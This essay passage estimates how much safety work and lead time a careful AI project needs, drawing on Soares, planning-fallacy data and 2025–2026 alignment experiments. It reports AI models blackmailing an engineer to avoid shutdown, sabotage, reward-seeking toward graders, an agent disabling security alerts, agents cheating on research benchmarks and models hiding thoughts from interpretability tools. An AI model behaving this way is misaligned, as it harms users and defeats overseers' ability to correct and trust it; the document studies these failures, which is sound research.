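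- **The team cannot change one part without breaking another.** It tries to stop the system from reasoning about geopolitics, and the system stops working altogether. One part had been managing the system's resources by giving another part imaginary questions about geopolitics.
- **New faults appear as the system grows or goes into use.** Parts that were in balance fall out of balance when the system gets more computing power, and one of them starts to dominate the rest.

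Soares expected several of these repairs to take many months each. If a team with a one-year lead needs two six-month repairs, and finds the second fault only after repairing the first, the repairs use up its whole lead. He also thought a team could find a fault and still fail to fix it, because removing the symptoms is usually much easier than removing the cause. A team that keeps removing symptoms will eventually see no more warnings, even though the system is just as dangerous as before.

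The stories in the list are invented, and Soares did not claim that any one of them was likely. They give a reason to expect unplanned delays, but no way to estimate the total length of those delays. An introduction to the published version concludes that the world needs a very safety-conscious group with a large enough resource advantage to hope for a lead of more than a year.

When Soares published the list, he warned readers not to take it too literally. He thought the real difficulty comes earlier and is "more embarrassing". A team would have a big pile of tensors (arrays of numbers) and some tools that give glimpses of what the AI is thinking. The team might learn from the tools that the AI is trying to kill everyone, and would not know how to fix it. Training the AI until the tools no longer showed such thoughts might only teach it to have them where the tools could not detect them.

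This comment changes what a lead is for. In the 2017 list, a team needs extra months to repair a system it broadly knows how to repair. According to the later comment, another year with the same system might achieve very little, and the team would have needed to choose a more understandable kind of AI years before. W would then be much larger than Yudkowsky's minimum. Researchers would need to run experiments to find out whether today's networks are that hard to correct.

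### Safety work that pays for itself

An AI company may have commercial reasons to do much of the safety work. Customers want an AI that understands what they mean, follows instructions and doesn't make things up. This is partly why companies train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If alignment makes an AI more useful, a project that skips it will have a worse product and may save little time.

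Software engineers have made a similar case. John Munson, a computer scientist whom Fishman interviewed, said that 80% of the cost of modern software comes after programmers first write it, because they don't get it right the first time. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* points out that the price of the unproved kernel excludes years of later debugging. Its author's group had developed a programming language, Cogent, that produces part of the proof automatically. In a test on two file-system functions, the labor of proving them correct fell from 1.4 to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines. The author estimated that the group had at least halved the cost gap and was confident that it would close the gap within a few years.

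He acknowledged that the functions were small and that the effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. The new file systems also put about twice the load on the processor. A project can therefore save labor on safety and still lose performance.

The best reply to the commercial argument is that rivals will do the profitable safety work too. Suppose alignment takes 12 months, and nine of those months also improve the product. A corner-cutting project that wants customers will do those nine months of work and skip the other three, so the careful project falls three months behind. The skipped work is likely to include whatever customers can't see, such as checking that an AI would still behave well if nobody could switch it off. Avoiding later repairs also doesn't help much if the race ends when the first general AI starts running.

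This reply shows that some extra time is probably still needed, but not that it amounts to 50%. The more time safety work saves elsewhere in the project, the smaller W becomes. Yudkowsky thought that even an easy property takes much longer to build in when it has to hold the first time, under conditions nobody can fully test. He had trouble imagining why anyone would disagree, and said that an experienced software manager would doubt that 1.5 times as long was enough. Data on ordinary software schedules give one reason to disagree, at least where a project can hire more people.

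### The planning fallacy and the record of forecasts

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when they know that their earlier projects ran late, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their theses when they would hand them in. The average prediction was 33.9 days. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than predicted. The researchers excluded four students who had still not finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students met their own best estimate.

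The researchers also asked the students how long they would take to finish if everything went as badly as it could. The average answer was 48.6 days, and only about half of the students finished by then. But the predictions still had some value, because students who expected to take longer generally did.

A project that plans its lead from its own estimate of W could make the same mistake. If it expects two years of safety work and runs over by 64%, it will need almost 3.3 years. The rival will probably run late too, but the project would still need a longer lead than it planned. Suppose the corner-cutting project expects to take three years and the careful one 4.5. If both take 64% longer, they finish after 4.9 and 7.4 years, and the gap grows from 1.5 years to about 2.5.

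Student theses differ greatly from AI research, but *Backward planning*, a later paper, cites studies that found the same bias in personal, academic and work-related tasks. In another of the 1994 experiments, the bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their predictions with relevant past experience. In *Planning Fallacy*, Yudkowsky likewise advises planners to ask how long similar projects took and to ignore what seems special about their own. No one has finished a friendly AI project, so planners have only earlier forecasts to consult.

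Those forecasts have mostly been too optimistic. In October 2000 Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute predicted that its AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute never built such an AI, and 26 years later nobody has a proven method for making one friendly. The forecast covered intelligence and friendliness together, so we can't tell from its failure which of them the institute underestimated more. The forecast also depended heavily on funding, and Buehler and colleagues note that people who promote large projects sometimes give optimistic dates to win support.

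Yudkowsky's estimate of the extra work rose as well, from at most 10% more programmer-hours in 2001 to at least 50% more time in 2017. The units differ, but the direction is clear. Legg's 2008 prediction that making AI friendly would take longer than building general AI has held up better.

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would aim to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, using a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month, less than a quarter of the way through the four years. The deadline is July 2027, and as of December 2026 the problems remain unsolved. The plan relied on AI to do much of the research, so the last seven months could bring more progress than the first seven did, but OpenAI no longer has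 the team that was supposed to meet the deadline.

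## Experiments on whether values are hard to specify

Trained models offer more direct evidence than engineering comparisons or old forecasts. Today's language models can answer questions about right and wrong in plain English, and researchers can train them in different ways and measure how their behavior changes. If giving an AI good values is easy, W is small and a careful project needs only a short lead.

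### The dispute over GPT-4

Yudkowsky used a story about a genie to show how hard it is to state what you want. In the story, you wish for your mother to be farther from the center of a building, and the genie throws her out of it. OpenAI's 2023 language model GPT-4 doesn't usually misinterpret requests in this way.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should therefore consider alignment easier than they had before. He accepted that they had never expected an advanced AI to be ignorant of human values, but he thought they had expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that could judge any outcome about as well as an ordinary person. He argued that GPT-4 was already close to being such a function, because anybody can ask it whether an outcome is good. Developers could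 in principle connect a later model of this kind to a system that searches for good outcomes.

Barnett supported this reading with the institute's own writing. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Yudkowsky also listed the complexity of value among five theses from which he concluded that friendliness adds a large but limited amount of difficulty.

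Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would become so good with language before it could match people in general science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If the remark had been right, AI would have understood language too late to help anyone specify values.

The main reply to Barnett is that knowing human values differs from acting on them. A con artist, for example, may know exactly what a victim wants without trying to provide it. Soares wrote that he saw most of the alignment problem as "about pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", and choosing what to point it at as the smaller part. Barnett, in what he called a rough caricature, put the institute's view at 99% for the first part and 1% for the second.

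Barnett used "value specification" to mean only stating what is good. A project also has to make its AI act on that statement, so W includes both tasks. Suppose W is two years and language models now do the first task without any work by the project. This would save the project a year if that task accounts for half of W, but only about a week if it accounts for 1%.

Another reply was that the hard part had always been finding goals that stay good when a powerful system pursues them, rather than making everyday moral judgments. Suppose a language model misjudges one plan in a thousand, and a more powerful system uses it to choose among a million plans. The model will misjudge about a thousand of them. If it gives a terrible plan the highest score, the system will choose that plan.

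Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, since Yudkowsky had written in his essay about the genie that the missing information was in an ordinary person's brain. He seems right about the essay, but the standard a project has to meet depends on what its AI will do. An AI that searches through millions of plans needs a more reliable judge than an AI that answers questions does. Some of the disagreement was also about what "values" means. Barnett meant the values people express when asked, while others meant what people would want if they knew much more and had thought for much longer, as in coherent extrapolated volition.

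*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues, however, that a model has to learn early what people mean by concepts such as honesty and helpfulness, which makes these concepts more likely to shape its motives. Natural selection, by contrast, could not aim human motives directly at genetic fitness.

GPT-4 therefore made it easier to state what is good, and Barnett's conclusion is right to that extent. But AI systems still sometimes misunderstand instructions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. GPT-4's good answers also concern situations that people can judge for themselves, so they are little evidence of how well a far more capable system would choose among outcomes that no person understands.

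### Teaching a model why

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one test, an AI working with a company's email learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. The highest rate was 96%, for Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic's summary page *Teaching Claude why*.

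In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and for a remedy that would also work outside the test. They concluded that the cause was a gap in the model's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included hardly any cases in which the AI could use tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

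The researchers then trained Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The sizes below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Size | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
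| The same kind of situation, but the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests much less than the other training data did, because the person had the dilemma and the AI only talked to them. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data about AIs resisting temptation. The model trained on it also had the best overall result in a broader automated audit.

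The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. This supports part of Barnett's case, since the developers described good behavior in ordinary language and relied on a model to apply the description to thousands of new cases.

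Documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs also helped, though none of the stories was designed for the tests. In one experiment, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that a grader scores highly.

In these experiments, a small amount of well-chosen data changed behavior in situations unlike those in the data, so less work remains. But the results also show how a project could think it had finished when it had not. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations similar to the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Soares had warned that a team may remove the symptoms of a fault and leave the cause, and training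 directly on a test makes that mistake easy.

In the experiments, training on situations like the tests reduced misbehavior in the tests, but not in the automated audit, which the researchers had kept separate from the training. A project's work would therefore take longer, because it would have to check many kinds of situation separately.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly used small and medium-sized models and had no systematic evidence about how their methods work as models grow. They did not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The tests also involve acts that people can easily recognize as wrong, such as blackmail in an email. A system far more capable than its developers could do harm in ways they would not notice.

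### Training in one field, testing in another

OpenAI's researchers got a similar result by a different method. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used a language model to write realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of fifteen traits, including truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and came with criteria for a good answer. In one, a warehouse manager wants to update the software of 620 working robots within 50 minutes to make their lights look brighter for a visitor. A good answer avoids updating them all and sets clear conditions for stopping.

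The researchers trained two models with the same amount of computing power. They trained one with only ordinary reinforcement learning, and replaced 5% of the other's ordinary data with the new conversations. The second model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of its gains and three of its losses were statistically significant.

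Another experiment provides stronger evidence that the training carried over. The researchers limited the special 5% to conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. When they instead left health and science out of that 5%, the model improved on health tests.

If a project can get improvements this broad by changing 5% of one stage of training, much of the work on present models may add little time to the project. A rival would also have a reason to do this work, because customers want truthful answers. But the model still needed much improvement, since its score on new conversations that tested seven of the traits rose from 0.41 to only 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

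The same paper gives a reason to expect many separate problems. If alignment were a single trait, a model that did well on one alignment test should do well on the others. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between two tests was only 0.107, where 1 would mean they ranked the models identically and 0 that their results were unrelated. One shared factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% expected by chance. So the problems probably have a common cause, but fixing it would still leave a lot to fix.

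The training also depends on graders that can tell a good answer from a bad one. People can write grading criteria for a warehouse update, but they may be unable to write them for a plan that only a superintelligence understands. The experiment can't show whether good behavior would carry over to such plans.

### Models that try to please their grader

A model can behave well in training for the wrong reason. It may have learned to do whatever it predicts its grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. While the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell this model from one that behaves well for the right reason. If the grader starts rewarding something else, a reward-seeking model will do that instead.

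*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. A user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Simply telling a model what its grader wants is an unreliable test, because the model may not believe it. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models on invented articles and textbooks that described the grader's preferences as facts. They made two copies of each model and taught them opposite facts. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in the Python programming language, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

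grader gap = r₁ − r₂

where r₁ is how often the first copy writes list comprehensions and r₂ is how often the second copy does. If the first writes them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. Because the two copies differ only in who prefers what, a general increase in list comprehensions cancels out.

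The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the gap stayed near zero. The training therefore made the models more responsive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

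The pattern also appeared in a test of honesty, in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish its task without it. A late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, but this belief made little difference to an early version's honesty.

The researchers tested the method on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. The model's average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. They also trained three models to favor the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the favored party each time on short programming tasks.

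This finding means a careful project may have more work left, because the training that makes a model more capable may also make it more of a reward-seeker. The project would have to prevent or undo that, while its rival could ignore it. Reward-seeking also makes W harder to estimate. A reward-seeking model can score well on safety tests because it expects good behavior to earn reward, so the project may think its work is done before it is.

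However, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The models and their training differ, so both results can be correct, but it is not safe to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. If developers can find out what prevented the effect in Olmo 3, the extra work of avoiding reward-seeking may be small.

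The o3 versions had also received no safety training, so their results don't show how the finished product behaves. The method works only on a model that believes the invented documents. In the forum discussion *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a reader wondered whether models believe them partly because developers don't yet use such measurements in training, so models haven't learned to distrust the documents. A far more capable system might recognize the documents as false, and a small gap would then mean little.

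### How training spreads unwanted traits

Reward-seeking is one example of a trait that developers never meant to encourage. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how such traits spread, with the help of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is 1 if an output has the trait and 0 otherwise, w is the output's reward, and w̄ is the average reward. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait tend to get higher rewards. The equation assumes each output becomes more common in proportion to its reward.

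Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user. Flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.5, so the overall average, w̄, is 0.52. The covariance between flattery and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016. Dividing this by w̄ gives the increase in the share of flattering answers after one round, which is about three percentage points, from 20% to 23%. After ten rounds the share is about 61%. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward flattery itself, as long as flattering answers tend to be better in some way that it does reward.

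The researchers tested this on small language models. They gave some outputs a trait that correlated with quality to varying degrees, and rewarded only quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. A trait that no output had at the start could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward.

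Developers can therefore reward the right thing and still get a trait they don't want. This adds to W because a project has to look for traits that happen to correlate with reward. Measuring these correlations early may also save time, since the project could correct its training before an unwanted trait becomes common. This kind of training could only make traits more common if the model already had them at the start, and the experiment doesn't show which traits a far more capable model would start with.

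In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common, and test it on several models. They want to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can address the cause. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to propose that more varied training may be one such pressure, because it makes reward-seeking more likely. With enough variety, reward-seeking could become the dominant strategy even if it was very rare at the start.

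Training a model on more kinds of tasks weakens tricks that work on only one kind, but leaves the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward as strong as before. If a model practices 10,000 tasks of ten kinds, a trick that works on only one kind gets about 1,000 chances to earn reward. If the tasks are of 1,000 kinds, the trick gets about ten. The general strategy gets 10,000 chances in both cases.

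This is awkward for a careful project, because Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied safety training improved behavior. When they added tools and more complicated instructions to the harmful requests they used in reinforcement learning, the model improved faster on the tests, even though the tools didn't help with any of the tasks. Both claims could be true, because variety favors any strategy that works everywhere, and caring about users may work as widely as pleasing the grader. A project has to make sure that the model learns to care about users rather than to please the grader, perhaps by training it on documents and stories before any grader is involved.

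If the hypothesis is right, W will grow as companies train their models on more kinds of tasks. But the mathematics only covers how training affects strategies that a model already uses at least occasionally, so we can't use it to predict what a superintelligence would do with a strategy that no present model has tried.

Researchers also disagree about whether learning to cheat leads to worse behavior. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks also became willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. Three remedies worked, including varied safety training. The post's own experiment, which used only reinforcement learning, produced cheating without extreme misbehavior. A project can't assume that every model that cheats has dangerous aims, so it has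 to find out whether its own does.

### Knowing when the work is finished

Current models can learn not to cheat, at least on tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which gave AI agents 25 scenarios with opportunities to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from several other developers cheated more than 10% of the time. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so safety and ability can improve together.

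A cheating rate of 0.8% is still high for an agent that has opportunities to cheat all day. If each opportunity is independent, an agent with 100 of them has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At a rate of 4.1%, the chance is about 98%. These rates may be acceptable in ordinary office work, where someone can correct the result, but not where one failure could be permanent.

Larger models also seem to behave better. The Chinese-language news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, says that among recent Claude models, an automated misalignment score falls from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. If the trend continued, making models more capable would accomplish some of the safety work. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, cautioned that larger models are also more aware of being tested, which makes the scores harder to interpret.

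OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how people were monitoring or grading them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One worry about tests is the reverse, that a model might behave better when it recognizes one. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing them. This is encouraging for present models, but it doesn't establish how a far more capable model would behave if it could always tell a test from real use.

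OpenAI also expects that test environments that seem realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor. A careful project would then have to repeat part of its safety work for each new generation, even if it had started early. That part of W would remain when the project could first build general AI, and it would have time to finish only if it had a lead.

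## How far safety research can be speeded up

A nine-month lead is enough for a project that can do two years of safety work in six months and then needs three more to become secure, but it's far too short for a project that does research at the ordinary pace. More staff, more computers and better AI tools can all make research faster, but some parts may still take just as long.

### Soares's model of serial time

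Nate Soares illustrated the problem with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of 180 pieces that each take one person five years. Different people can work on these pieces at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, because every step in a piece depends on the one before.

Ten researchers would need 100 years for all of this, 20 would need 50, and 40 would need 25. With 40, four would work on the long pieces while the other 36 did five short pieces each. Even 10,000 researchers would be no faster than 40, because the long pieces would still take 25 years.

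Soares used the model to argue against researchers who justify work on AI capability by saying that it helps alignment more than it helps capability. If general AI is 26 years away and their work brings it two years closer, the remaining 24 years are too few to finish the long pieces, even if the same work completes all 900 person-years of short ones.

He thought that observing how present models behave was mostly parallel work, which many people can do at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals was mostly serial. In his reading of the history of science, a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a new generation, trained on those ideas, finds a better approach. He considered 25 years optimistic for that kind of progress, and he expected a few years at most between the first rough general AI and the end of the race. A lead of a year or two would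 be almost useless for this conceptual work unless the project had nearly finished it beforehand.

The numbers in the model are invented, and nobody has measured how much of alignment research is serial. One of Soares's examples of slow conceptual work, general relativity, took Einstein about eight years. In an imaginary dialogue Soares wrote, another researcher predicts that far more talent and money will go into alignment once there is a dangerous AI to study. Soares replied that the additional researchers would not have any more years to do the work.

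His reply is convincing about human researchers but less so about AI researchers, which can be faster as well as more numerous. An AI that reasons ten times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in two and a half years, if no step has to wait for an experiment. AI companies also train new generations of models in months. But a new model learns from much the same text as the last one, so it may not bring the fresh outlook that Soares hoped a new generation of people would bring.

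Soares also claimed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a skilled team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, talented newcomers usually started their own research direction and did little to speed up anyone else's. He thought this was true even of Yudkowsky and Christiano.

Adding researchers can improve the odds of solving the problem even when it doesn't speed up the work. If ten programs each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. This assumes that the programs fail for unrelated reasons and that people can recognize the one that worked.

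### Work that cannot be hurried

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, applies to the required lead. Let f be the share of the safety work that always takes the ordinary amount of time, and let m be the speed-up of the rest. The project finishes in time if

W(f + (1 − f)/m) + V ≤ L

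where W is the remaining safety work, V is the time it takes to become secure and L is the lead. Suppose W is two years, half of it is fixed and m is 4. The fixed half takes one year and the other half takes three months, so the work takes 1.25 years and not six months. If V is three months, the project needs a lead of 18 months instead of nine.

| Speed-up of the rest (m) | Lead needed if nothing is fixed | Lead needed if a quarter is fixed | Lead needed if half is fixed |
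|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 months | 18 months | 21 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13.5 months | 18 months |
| 8 | 6 months | 11.25 months | 16.5 months |
| No limit | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |

When half the work takes a fixed amount of time, speeding up the other half eightfold instead of fourfold saves only six weeks. The project would gain more by finding a way to shorten the fixed half, or by doing it years earlier.

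The rival also has work it can't speed up, such as long training runs. In the earlier example, a rival with 27 months of work left needed less than seven months after a fourfold speed-up. If the rival can't speed up half of that work, it needs about 17 months, and a leader that needs 18 months finishes only about a month later.

Amdahl's law can be too pessimistic, because researchers may change how they work when one part of it becomes much faster. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, examined Anthropic's report that its contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed they had spent half their time coding before AI. If research needed code and other work in a fixed ratio, even instant coding could only double the output of both, by freeing the half of their time spent coding, so an eightfold increase in code would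 be impossible.

Kwa therefore preferred a model from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which people can partly replace one kind of work with another. A researcher might run ten quick experiments, for example, instead of thinking for a week about which one to run. In this model a researcher's total output rises by

U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. Research also depends on computing power, and with a rough allowance for that, Kwa got a speed-up of about 1.8 for research and development as a whole.

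Kwa allowed for the fact that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, useful output has risen by a factor of about 4.4, and his estimate for a researcher falls to roughly 2. Even a 4.4-fold rise in code is more than a strict bottleneck would allow. But replacing one kind of work with another has limits. More code can't shorten a safety test that must observe an AI for three months.

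### How much AI speeds up capability research

The best evidence on the speed of AI research at a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews, according to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

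Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into one index. METR found that this index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years. After weighing the other evidence, METR put the overall speed-up at around 2 and said that 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. Researchers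 still mostly used AI as an assistant, and it did not run the research by itself.

METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks with results that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, noted that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had shown no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models explain part of the difference. The company's own estimate was 1.7 before METR added data from them.

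Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. A company that wants to keep its lead has good reason to hide such details, but the public then has to trust METR's judgment.

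A company may also be late to recognize an acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's estimate is about capability and doesn't directly measure the speed of safety research, but it does help show how fast safety research might need to become. Suppose a careless rival with 27 months of work left gets the same doubling and arrives after 13.5 months. If the leader needs three months to become secure, it has 10.5 months for its two years of safety work. It must work about 2.3 times as fast if all of that work can be speeded up. If a quarter of it can't be, the rest must go 4 times as fast. If half can't be, that half alone takes 12 months, so no speed-up of the rest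 is enough.

### Tests of AI systems doing safety research

Several research groups have given AI agents real alignment problems and compared their results with people's. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise an AI more intelligent than themselves.

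The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models a training method closes. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect teaching, a method that gets the strong model to 70% closes half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and closed 23% of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time at a cost of about $18,000.

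This doesn't mean that the agents did safety research four times as fast as people, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and check their scores as often as they liked. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another promising idea failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance.

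The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether their score rose. Others noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and so avoided having to learn from a weak teacher.

A later experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten familiar faults, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. A team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small model with it and saw the score. The agent could repeat this for up to 48 hours but had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact. The researchers kept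 one test for each fault hidden from the agents, and models trained with the leading method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden tests.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had only one attempt, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers paid people $150.

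Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to a real company's problem. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best one, which used only about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The audit covered the same ten faults Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that the model was almost as safe in general.

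These experiments also bear on Soares's claim about stacking. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents from reading one another's findings on flattery, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement, down from 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be partly luck. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents made faster progress when each started in a different direction. Soares saw separate directions as a reason why researchers failed to help one another, but they were useful here, probably because every agent was trying to raise the same score and could see which ideas had worked. AI researchers may therefore stack well on problems with a clear score, but the deepest problems in alignment still lack one.

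People may remain important for choosing what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create new tests for AI systems and found that people still played a crucial part in coming up with ideas. The agents were also not good enough at finding places where a system could cheat. But Chen and colleagues found that once the tests already existed, starting an agent with a human idea made no difference to its performance. If people take several months to choose good tests, those months belong to the fixed share of the work, however fast the agents are afterwards.

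### Why safety may gain less than capability

Capability researchers can quickly see whether a change has worked, but nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI will behave well when it could do serious harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI may therefore produce a lot of safety research that is convincing but wrong.

Their argument applies even if the AI doesn't sabotage its work. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear standard of success and are hard for people to judge well, such as deciding what good behavior in a test implies about behavior elsewhere. An AI trained on people's judgments of such work learns to produce what they approve of, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones people don't notice.

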